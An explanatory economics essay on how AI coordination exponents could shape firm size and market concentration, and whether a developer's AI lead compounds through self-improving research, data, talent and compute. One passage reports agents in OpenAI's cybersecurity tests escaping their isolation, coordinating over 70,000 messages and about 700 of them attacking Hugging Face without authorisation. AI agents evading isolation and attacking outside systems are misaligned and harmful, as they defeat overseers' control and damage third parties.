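Output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^γ · 1/(1 + m)

Each part stands for a different effect:

- *L* is the harmonic mean of the firm's average skill at two tasks, so the weaker skill limits it.
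- e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly while the firm is small, then levels off at about 5.75.
- (1 + m)^γ is what workers gain by building on what their colleagues have done.
- 1/(1 + m) is the loss from splitting attention among more and more colleagues.

The last two parts multiply to (1 + m)^(γ − 1), which falls as the firm grows whenever γ is below 1. A small firm gains more from dividing up the work than it loses to this drag, but a large firm loses more than it gains. Output per worker peaks where the two effects balance:

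1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − γ)/(1 + m), so best size = 1.75/(1 − γ) − 1

If every worker became ten times more competent, the firm would produce ten times as much, but its best size would stay the same. Better coordination does increase the best size, from 6 workers at a coordination level of 0.75 to about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call AI above this level "supercooperative".

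The formula gives these outputs per worker when competence is 1:

| Workers in the firm | Coordination 0.75 | Coordination 0.97 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 57 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 11.5 |

With coordination at 0.75, a firm of 1,000 produces less than half as much per worker as a firm of six, so it would have little chance of surviving. At 0.97, a firm of 1,000 produces only about 6% less per worker than a firm of 57. It could easily make up the difference, for example by spreading the cost of training an AI over more copies. Coordination can therefore fall somewhat short of 1 without being much of an obstacle to large firms.

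In a large firm, the gain from dividing up the work has already levelled off, so total output is roughly proportional to m^γ, where m is the number of workers and γ is coordination. The exponent on m is called the scaling exponent, and in this example it equals γ. Doubling the workforce multiplies output by 1.68 if the exponent is 0.75, and by 2.07 if it is 1.05.

The best sizes aren't predictions. Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and in other examples they replace the 1.75 with values from 0.02 to 3. Doubling the 1.75 to 3.5 would raise the best size at a coordination of 0.75 from 6 to 13. The threshold of 1 doesn't depend on this number.

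### Fourteen people and an AI

Imas and colleagues illustrate the model with an economy of fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing. Six are writers, with the reverse scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 for both skills, but their coordination is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else.

A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because the product also needs writing. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", since the team has a combination of skills that none of its members has. The twelve specialists produce 165 units in two firms of six. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises output to 182, even though the coordinators are the worst in the economy at both tasks. Merging everyone into one firm of fourteen would reduce output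 to 176.

Firms can then rent copies of an AI, all with the same abilities, for a price of 1 per copy. They sell in two markets. The large market buys any amount at the going price. The small market buys less as the price rises, and never more than 200 units. The results depend on what the AI is good at:

| Type of AI | Best size of an all-AI firm | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|---|
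| Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence): about as competent and coordinated as the average person | About 7 | AI firms, plus all 14 people | AI firms |
| Supercompetent: better than everyone at both tasks, with average coordination | About 7 | AI firms that also employ the coordinators | Teams of coders and writers |
| Supercooperative: coordination above 1, but no better than the best people at the tasks | No limit | One giant AI firm | All-human firms and mixed firms |
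| Superintelligent: better than everyone at both tasks, with coordination above 1 | No limit | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers, alongside AI firms |

Supercompetent AI is better than any human at both tasks, yet its firms have about seven workers each. One firm takes the large market when AI is supercooperative, even though that AI may have quite modest skills. A benchmark that tests one AI at a time would rank the supercompetent AI far higher and would not show that supercooperative AI leads to a giant firm.

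Coordinators' pay and jobs depend heavily on this one ability. With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39), because a coordinator makes a whole team of very capable copies more productive. With supercooperative AI, some coordinators lose their jobs, and with superintelligent AI, all of them do.

People can still compete in the small market because a giant firm would need to sell far more than 200 units to bring its costs down. They can also compete by accepting low enough wages, since AI workers cost money to run. Imas and colleagues stress that the superintelligent case describes AI only slightly past the threshold, and they don't work out what happens to jobs if AI keeps improving.

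### One firm or many

The paper's third proposition generalises the result for the large market. It considers what happens as a market grows without limit:

- If the AI's scaling exponent is below 1, the largest firm's share of output falls towards zero. Firms stay near a limited size, so the industry grows by adding more of them.
- If the exponent is above 1, one giant firm takes nearly everything. The sum of the squared market shares approaches 1, which corresponds to 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

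The proposition doesn't cover an exponent of exactly 1.

A single firm wins because splitting up production raises its cost. If the exponent is γ, a large AI firm can make a quantity *Q* at a cost proportional to Q^(1/γ). Dividing the same output equally among *n* firms multiplies the total cost by n^(1 − 1/γ):

| Scaling exponent | Extra cost with two firms | Extra cost with ten firms |
|---|---|---|
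| 1.01 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.05 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 115% |

An exponent slightly above 1 therefore gives a giant firm only a slight advantage. Many buyers would pay an extra 1% to have a second supplier in case the first failed. The model has a sharp threshold because its markets always reach the arrangement that creates the most value at the least cost, even if the saving is tiny. In a real economy, the exponent would probably have to be well above 1 before one firm took over a whole market for this reason alone.

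### Why firms might grow and then shrink

AI might make firms smaller before it makes them larger. If AI workers are good at their tasks but coordinate worse than people, a firm that replaces people with AI lowers its average coordination. Suppose coordination is 0.9 for people and 0.7 for AI. A firm that is half AI averages 0.8, and its best size is about eight workers. If the AI becomes more competent and the firm moves to 80% AI, the average drops to 0.74 and the best size falls to about six. The smaller firm may still produce more than the larger one did.

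The opposite happens once AI coordinates better than people. If coordination is 0.9 for people and 0.95 for AI, a firm that is half AI has a best size of about 22. If the AI improves to 0.97, the best size rises to about 26 with the same mix of workers. Coordination also matters more in a larger firm, so the firm has a reason to use more AI. At 80% AI, its average coordination is 0.956 and its best size is about 39. Imas and colleagues call this a "size amplifier".

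Firms can shrink again after coordination passes 1, because customers want only so much. Suppose a market buys a million units whatever the price, all firms use only AI, and competence stays at 1. The formula then gives:

| Coordination | Number of firms | Workers per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | About 60,000 | 6 |
| 0.97 | About 3,500 | 57 |
| 0.99 | About 1,100 | 174 |
| 1.01 | 1 | About 154,000 |
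| 1.05 | 1 | About 98,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 | About 23,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 | About 3,100 |

The number of workers per firm rises steeply around 1, then falls by 98% between 1.01 and 1.5. The remaining firm still makes every sale, and it is no less able than before, because its 3,100 AI workers do as much as 154,000 did. A government that measured concentration by counting employees, or even copies of a model, could easily conclude that concentration was falling.

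### A giant without a monopoly profit

The giant firm in this model has no special technology. Every firm can rent as many copies of the same AI as it wants at the same price. Free entry keeps profit at zero. An outsider may propose to reorganise the whole industry, with new firms, prices and wages, and the proposal succeeds if the outsider can profit from it without making any worker or consumer worse off. If the giant charged more than its costs, an outsider would replace it with an identical firm that charged less.

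A firm could therefore hold nearly all the ability in its market without making monopoly profits. Customers would benefit from its low costs. People who worry about concentration might still object, because one organisation would direct almost all the AI workers.

Real entrants would find it much harder to replace a giant. If the exponent were 1.05, a challenger with a tenth of the giant's workforce would produce about 11% less per worker. To match the giant's costs, it would have to rent as many copies and win over nearly all the customers at about the same time. Most customers would probably wait to see whether the challenger survived, and the giant could cut its prices in the meantime. The giant could then charge somewhat more than its costs, so the model's zero profit looks optimistic.

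The model also leaves out the AI's developer. It assumes that copies never run out and that their price doesn't rise when one firm rents a million of them. But a single developer that owned the only supercooperative AI could raise the rent or keep the AI for its own use.

Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. They argue that a single firm would probably not take over because of regulation, competition between AI providers, limits on capacity and rigid supply contracts. Their proposition also covers only one market at a time, so it doesn't show whether a giant in software would be good at insurance. Even an exponent above 1 in every industry might therefore leave a society with hundreds of giants.

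### Teams that ignore each other

A low exponent might not keep firms small, either. With coordination at 0.78, a firm of 7,000 AI workers produces only about 28% as much as 1,000 separate firms of seven. But the large firm's owner could match the separate firms' output by dividing the workers into 1,000 teams of seven that work independently.

The model doesn't allow a large firm to split its workers into independent teams, because a firm's output depends only on how many workers it has and what they are like. This restriction is reasonable for human firms, where teams compete for budgets and senior managers find it hard to leave them alone. It is less convincing for AI workers, which have no careers to protect. If the exponent is below 1, a firm gains nothing by making all its AI workers collaborate closely, but it needn't break up. Any other benefit of size, such as private data that every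 team can use, could still make the large firm more productive.

If teams are completely separate, doubling their number doubles output, so the exponent is 1. Imas and colleagues show that with these constant returns, their model gives the same results as older models of automation, and the boundaries between firms don't affect efficiency.

A high exponent doesn't guarantee large firms either, because AI workers might cooperate across company boundaries. By Coase's reasoning, the size of firms depends on how much better coordination is inside a firm than between firms. If the AI workers of ten companies could collaborate as well as those of one, better coordination wouldn't be a reason to merge. Pathways AI, in an essay on groups of AI agents, expects arrangements that combine agents from different AI companies soon. In Imas and colleagues' model, each firm makes its product alone, without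 buying half-finished work from another.

### What experiments have found

The available measurements put the exponent for AI well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite a range of 0.48 to 0.68 from Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling*, published in September 2026 (a swarm is a large group of AI agents working in parallel). The range implies the following outputs, compared with a single agent:

| Agents | Exponent 0.48 | Exponent 0.68 | Exponent 1 |
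|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 23 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 525 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 759 | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |

With exponents like these, a million agents on one problem would do the work of between 759 and 12,000 agents that wasted no effort. The formula for the best firm size, given the same exponents, produces firms with only two to four AI workers. Imas and colleagues chose the exponents for people, 0.75 and 0.97, for their example and didn't measure them, so the comparison doesn't show that AI coordinates worse than people.

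The experiments also compared running more agents with letting one agent reason for longer, which are both ways to use more compute on a problem. Imas and colleagues report that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of longer reasoning, citing Ord and a June 2026 paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna, *The Ringelmann effect in multi-agent LLM systems*.

The amount of text a model can keep in view at once limits both longer reasoning and large groups of agents. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord puts this limit at about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that past it the model has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning. He guesses that the gains from longer reasoning would then slow down, and that adding agents might become competitive. But agents have to exchange summaries too, because if ten of them each produce 900,000 tokens, none can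 read everything the others have written. Most of the tests stopped before reaching this limit, so they don't show which method it hurts more.

### The value of speed

Ord's exponents leave out the value of finishing sooner, as Imas and colleagues point out. Suppose one AI worker would need 100 days for a project. With an exponent of 0.6, a group of 100 does about 16 times as much per day as one, so it finishes in just over six days but uses about 630 worker-days of computing instead of 100. At a hypothetical price of $20 per worker-day, the project costs about $12,600 instead of $2,000, so the organisation pays about $113 extra for each day it saves.

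A drug company with a valuable medicine in development would pay that to finish sooner, whereas a hobbyist would wait. In a race for a patent, a small firm using the cheaper method would finish three months behind. Large groups of AI workers could therefore favour rich organisations even if the exponent stays far below 1.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam reviews the experiments and reaches a similar view. He finds that more agents help solve many problems faster, but that their help with harder problems often diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like and the returns could change.

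His distinction matters for concentration because most firms have many ordinary jobs to do and few problems that nobody has solved. A bank can give each of a million customers a separate AI adviser, and the millionth adviser will be about as useful as the first. The low exponents apply when agents have to work on the same problem, such as designing a new chip or the next AI model.

### Where groups of agents go wrong

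Some experiments help explain why agents combine badly. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares a single agent with four kinds of group. In one kind, the agents worked separately and combined their results only at the end. The other three used a central coordinator, direct communication between agents, or a mix of both. The tasks covered financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game and office work.

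According to Imas and colleagues, that study, which first appeared in December 2025, found that adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Groups without coordination multiplied early errors by up to 17.2. Sequential planning is a difficult test for any group because each step depends on the one before, which leaves little work to divide. A firm would give such work to one agent. The errors are more worrying because a firm can't always tell which early mistakes will matter later.

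Imas and colleagues also cite Cemri and others, who found in a March 2025 paper that groups of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. The agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they passed on work and didn't check results properly. These problems are common in human firms too. But we can't tell much about returns to size from a failure rate unless we know how often one agent fails at the same tasks alone, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for any model available at the time.

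### Agents that learn to cooperate

Most models in the older experiments had probably never practised working together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, compared the AIs of June 2025 to cavemen because they worked in isolation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

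This result is impressive, but it doesn't give an exponent, because nobody has reported how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got. In a September 2026 interview that Imas and colleagues cite, Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. He also said that groups are difficult to train because agents easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

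Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, reports in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that agents have become much better at organising themselves. He had expected people to need time to work out how to design groups of agents carefully, much as they would build a company, but he now thinks newer models can organise the work themselves. His opinion is informed by using the systems, not by measurements.

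Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, describes a system that splits a large task into pieces and gives them to worker agents, which usually run on cheaper models. The group grows with the task instead of following a fixed plan. Cursor has used the system to build a web browser, solve mathematical problems and find security flaws. Each worker needs information only about its own piece, whereas a single agent would have to keep track of the whole project. Human firms have hierarchies for much the same reason. Cursor has an interest in promoting its product, but the range of projects suggests that the method isn't limited to one type of work.

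The most dramatic example of cooperation happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pathways AI considers the group more coherent than any before it. Some agents became leaders, mostly because they had come across useful information and shared it.

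Imas and colleagues count the same incident as a failure of coordination. The agents had talked each other into false beliefs about how OpenAI would grade them, and acted on those beliefs instead of doing their assigned tasks. A workforce that can organise 700 members without a manager could be extremely productive, but a company would need to know that the agents were working on the right thing. If it had to check every message, it would lose much of the gain.

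### An experiment that could settle it

Most benchmarks test one AI at a time. Imas and colleagues report, for example, that leading models in 2025 matched or beat experienced professionals on 48–71% of the well-defined tasks in OpenAI's GDPval. Such results measure competence, which in their economic model has no direct effect on the best size of a firm.

They recommend measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy has the same amount of compute. If *N* copies produce *Y*, the exponent between two group sizes is

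γ = log(Y₂/Y₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

If 100 copies complete 80 features of a large program and 1,000 copies complete 700, the exponent over that range is 0.94. The features would have to work together in one program, because unrelated features would only show that copies can work separately. The task would also need to be large enough for a bigger group to keep producing more. A test scored in percent is unsuitable, since a group that scores 60% can't double its score.

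Small experiments couldn't locate the threshold precisely. After a tenfold increase in size, a group with an exponent of 1.02 would produce only about 10% more than one with 0.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a thousandfold increase, the difference would be 32%. The exponent might also change with size, whereas the model assumes that it settles at one value for large firms. For example, copies that cooperate well in a group of 1,000 might not do so in a group of a million.

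Three comparisons would make the results much more useful. Researchers could give the same total compute to one agent that reasons for longer, to test whether a group does better than a single agent. They could split the copies between two companies that keep some information secret, which would show how much common ownership helps. And they could give the same project to human teams of different sizes, since firms run by AI will compete with firms run by people.

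Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models. Imas and colleagues warn that if an economy is already close to the threshold, an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise it. If the exponent rose from 0.6 to 0.9 within a few generations, that would therefore be a serious sign that giant firms were becoming possible, even though the formula still gives a best size of only 16 or 17 workers at 0.9.

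## Does a lead in AI grow, and can it be kept?

The first developer to train AI workers that cooperate well in groups of thousands could run a much larger organisation than anyone else, but only until others could train, rent or download something similar. A three-month lead might win it a few contracts, while a ten-year lead might let it take over whole industries. Concentration therefore depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast its advances reach everyone else.

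### Growth against leakage

An invented equation shows how these two speeds combine. Let *G* be the gap between the leader and its followers, in points on an index of AI capability. Each year it changes at the rate

dG/dt = d + rG − ℓG

- *d* is how many points a year the leader would pull ahead if its lead made no difference to anyone, for example because it has more chips.
- *r* measures compounding. For each point of lead, the leader gains an extra *r* points a year.
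- ℓ measures leakage. For each point they are behind, the followers gain an extra ℓ points a year by copying the leader, hiring its staff or renting its models.

If leakage is stronger than compounding, the gap settles at d/(ℓ − r). Otherwise it never stops growing.

Suppose the leader's own research brings 15 points a year and the followers' brings 10, so *d* is 5. Let ℓ be 1. Without compounding, the gap settles at 5 points and everyone then gains 15 points a year, so the followers reach each level four months after the leader. The table adds compounding:

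| Compounding (r) | Gap settles at | Leader then gains | Followers' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 15 points a year | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 20 points a year | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 25 points | 35 points a year | 8.6 months |
| 1 | Never settles | More every year | Approaches 12 months |

A lengthening lag is therefore a sign of compounding, but not proof, because a fall in leakage to 0.5 would double the lag to eight months even without compounding. Compounding can also occur with a steady lag. With *r* at 1, the lag levels off at a year, but the gap keeps growing by 5 points annually because the leader makes more progress each year than the year before.

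Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind until October 2025, and have been about four months behind since January 2026. It's hard to conclude much from one extra month. In the example, if *r* jumped from 0 to 0.5, the lag would lengthen only from 4 months to about 4.6 in the first year, and measurement error could easily hide a change that small.

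### AI that helps to build AI

A lead would compound most directly if the leader's AI sped up research on the next model. Anthropic's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into a text editor. The company's agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its AI model, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research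 and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

These figures don't show how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. Anthropic also compiled the index itself, from internal records such as Slack messages.

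Surveying the staff may not settle the matter. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

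Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Their basic loop has three links:

1. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute.
2. A more capable model adds to the research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1%. The elasticity for the third link accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1. If the product is less than 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people or chips.

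Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

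Even a loop below the threshold can be valuable. At 9% instead of 15%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. An improvement from new staff or chips then leads, through better AI, to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. If the loop's strength stays constant, the total is 2.5 times the original improvement. A developer that adds chips faster than its rivals would therefore gain more from them than without the loop, but it would have to keep adding them.

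The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues review studies that put the annual gain between 1.5-fold, for small models, and tenfold. They measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort triples every year, a threefold gain in efficiency gives a return of 1, while a tenfold gain gives about 2.1. Other things equal, doubling the return would cut the required 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% they estimate. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore not a reliable safety margin.

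The loop could also accelerate for a while and then run out of improvements to make. For example, if the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip use 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where computers can easily check the results, without becoming much better at most other work. A developer could then have a large lead in AI research but only a small one in anything its customers pay for.

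None of this puts one developer further ahead of another if both have the same loop. In the equation, *r* counts only the help that the leader gets and its followers don't. On the 9% estimate, a 5-point advantage in AI would make a developer's research about 54% more productive than a rival's, while a 1-point advantage would make it only 9% more productive. Followers would fall less far behind if they could rent the leader's best model for their own research, so keeping the model private affects both leakage and how fast the lead compounds.

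Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that several AI companies are pursuing the same goal, and that OpenAI gave an update on its progress in September. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus that treats the goal as urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop".

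Leaders sometimes have to slow down, though. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If a developer four months ahead stopped for two months while its followers continued at the same pace, it would lose about half its lead.

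### Data from customers

Customers can also help a leader improve, through what economists call a data loop. A navigation app with more drivers has better information about traffic, which attracts more drivers. An AI developer or adopter might similarly learn from people's corrections to its AI workers' output.

The strength of the data loop, like that of the research loop, depends on multiplying the effects of its steps. As an invented example, suppose 1% more data makes a product 0.1% better, and a product that is 1% better attracts 2% more use. If data grows in proportion to use, the original 1% leads to only 0.2% more data, and the effect soon fades. A loop can therefore exist without giving anyone a growing lead.

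Returns to data diminish quickly when a firm is estimating something simple. A retailer that wants to know what share of its customers would buy a product can learn it to within about one percentage point from 10,000 randomly chosen customers. A rival with 100 times as many can learn it to within about 0.1 points, but that extra precision would rarely decide who wins the market.

Rare events are different because even a large dataset may contain few examples of them. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 car journeys, a company with records of a million journeys has about ten examples to learn from, and a company with 100 million has about a thousand. Tesla's driving data, which Patel cites as an advantage that others can't copy, is probably most valuable for cases like this. The same might be true of data from AI workers that handle unusual legal disputes or equipment failures.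 Hadfield and Koh expect that AI workers would keep improving from their own data, which seems more plausible for this sort of work than for demand forecasts.

Better methods may make a large dataset less valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they already have. If so, a follower with a tenth of the leader's data might match the leader's present model in a few years. The leader would benefit from the better methods too, but if its returns to data are already diminishing, its extra data would give it a shrinking advantage.

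The company that trains a model doesn't necessarily get the data from its use. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches companies for investors, gives two examples involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. American hosting companies offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 without keeping customers' data. Cursor has built its coding model, Composer 2.5, on the earlier Kimi K2.5. Cursor can adapt the model to how its customers work, and Moonshot may learn nothing from them.

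### How far ahead the best models are

Developers at the top are close together on at least one popular measure. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives each company's rating in March 2026. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is *D* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The last column applies it to Anthropic's lead:

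| Developer | Rating | Share of votes Anthropic should win against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

So a company that had to use DeepSeek's model instead of Anthropic's would get the less popular answer only somewhat more than half the time. But people vote on answers to their own questions, many of which are easy enough for any good model. The differences could be much larger on a week-long engineering project, where one early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

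Open-weight models have fallen somewhat further behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. If these are percentages of the Arena rating, the later gap is about 50 points, which means the closed model would win roughly 57% of votes between the two. A firm with only an open-weight model would still be far closer to the frontier than a firm with no AI.

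A downloaded model still costs money to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which is more than any single AI chip can hold, so a small firm would normally rent the model from a hosting company. It could at least choose between hosts, and none of them could charge much more than the others for the same model.

### Copying through a model's answers

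A developer that sells access to its best model also lets outsiders learn from it. A follower can put thousands of difficult questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The follower never sees the weights, and it may copy the answers without acquiring all of the ability behind them, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

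The leader can forbid copying in its terms of sale, but enforcing the ban is harder. Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers in 2026, according to Sacra. In its prospectus, it estimated that 5–7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). That figure covers all violations, and the share due to copying could be small. Still, a company that discovers violations only after it has been paid can't be confident of stopping every copier in time.

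Selling to fewer people would reduce this leakage, but also the revenue available for the next model. A leader that expects followers to catch up soon anyway has good reason to sell widely while it is still ahead.

### What falling prices show

Prices are another way to measure leakage. A developer can charge well above its costs while it alone has a certain capability, but once others have it too, competition should push the price down. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, which is some evidence that leads don't last. It isn't conclusive, because cheaper chips and more efficient models would lower even a monopolist's price.

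Customers also disagree with developers about what has become cheaper. Developers charge per token, but customers want finished jobs. Sacra lists the prices of two Anthropic models in late 2026. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model writes, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Suppose a programming job takes two million tokens in and 200,000 out:

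| Model | One attempt | Attempts needed (invented) | Cost of the finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $6 | 6 | $36 |
| Fable 5.1 | $30 | 1 | $30 |

The model with the lower price per token costs more here. A follower could therefore match the leader on short tests and charge 80% less per token, but still be a poor substitute on long jobs.

Total bills have risen. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. In June, Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But customers also gave their AI much more to do, so the cost of each task may still have fallen.

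Competition had not yet forced Anthropic into drastic price cuts by the autumn. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been.

### People who change jobs

Employees carry know-how to their next employer, including knowledge that no document or model contains. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks* found that top firms take a rising share of AI specialists, but it also shows how often the top firms change. The study uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022.

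The 10% of firms that hired the most AI specialists made 55.8% of AI specialist hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less so than other hiring.

Firms that had hired more AI specialists in the past also tended to hire more new ones. The researchers estimated an exponent relating a firm's new AI hires to its total past AI hires. An exponent of 1 means that a firm with ten times the past hires makes ten times as many new ones. The exponent was 1.046 in the United States, which means about 11 times as many, and 1.239 in Southeast Asia, which means about 17 times as many. For other workers, the exponents were slightly below 1. The pattern for AI specialists looks like compounding, though the firms that hired the most may simply have been attractive employers all along.

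If the advantage were strong, the same firms should have stayed on top. They often didn't. The researchers defined a core of the most central 10% of firms in the hiring network, and looked at how many were still in it a year later:

| Region | Stayed in the AI core | Stayed in the core for other workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

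If the American rates applied independently each year and no firm returned, about 20% of an AI core would remain after five years, compared with about 61% of the core for other workers. The share going to the top firms rose even though the firms at the top changed. Hiring data from a single year would therefore make the leaders look more secure than they were.

The data ends in the year ChatGPT was released and includes data analysts at banks as well as chief scientists at AI developers, so it can't show whether today's leading developers lose their best researchers faster than they replace them. Departures may also hurt an employer less once its AI has learned most of what its researchers know, although the new employer still gains that knowledge.

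### What a leader can withhold

Developers don't have to sell everything they make. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Most customers can therefore use the model's general ability but not all of its ability in those fields. Anthropic restricts access for safety, but this concentrates ability in the approved organisations just as it would if the motive were profit.

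A developer could also keep its best model for internal use. That would stop rivals from training on its answers and customers from renting it. The open-weight lag would then understate the developer's lead, because it compares only models that outsiders can test. If a leader used each model internally for six months before releasing it, and open-weight models matched it four months after release, the true lead would be ten months.

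A developer that keeps a model secret gets no revenue or data from customers using it, so it needs another way to pay for its chips. Secrecy would make most sense if the model greatly sped up research, or if the developer could use it to run profitable businesses of its own.

Compute is harder for followers to obtain than ideas, because many developers can use the same algorithm at once but not the same chip. Developers also have to reserve much of their capacity years ahead. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The company must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

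Developers that haven't reserved compute pay more when capacity is short. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, which it gave as the main reason its profit margin fell in the third quarter. A smaller rival might not find capacity it could afford. But if demand is lower than expected, developers must still pay for the chips they reserved, while a follower that waited could rent the same capacity for less.

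In the equation, reserved compute mainly raises *d*, the leader's advantage from its own resources. This makes the gap larger, but the gap would grow for ever only if the lead brought in enough money to keep widening the difference in chips.

Investors can supply that money long before customers do. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, over three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. But its rivals have access to the same investors. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, raised $85.7 billion in June.

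### Will one developer win the market?

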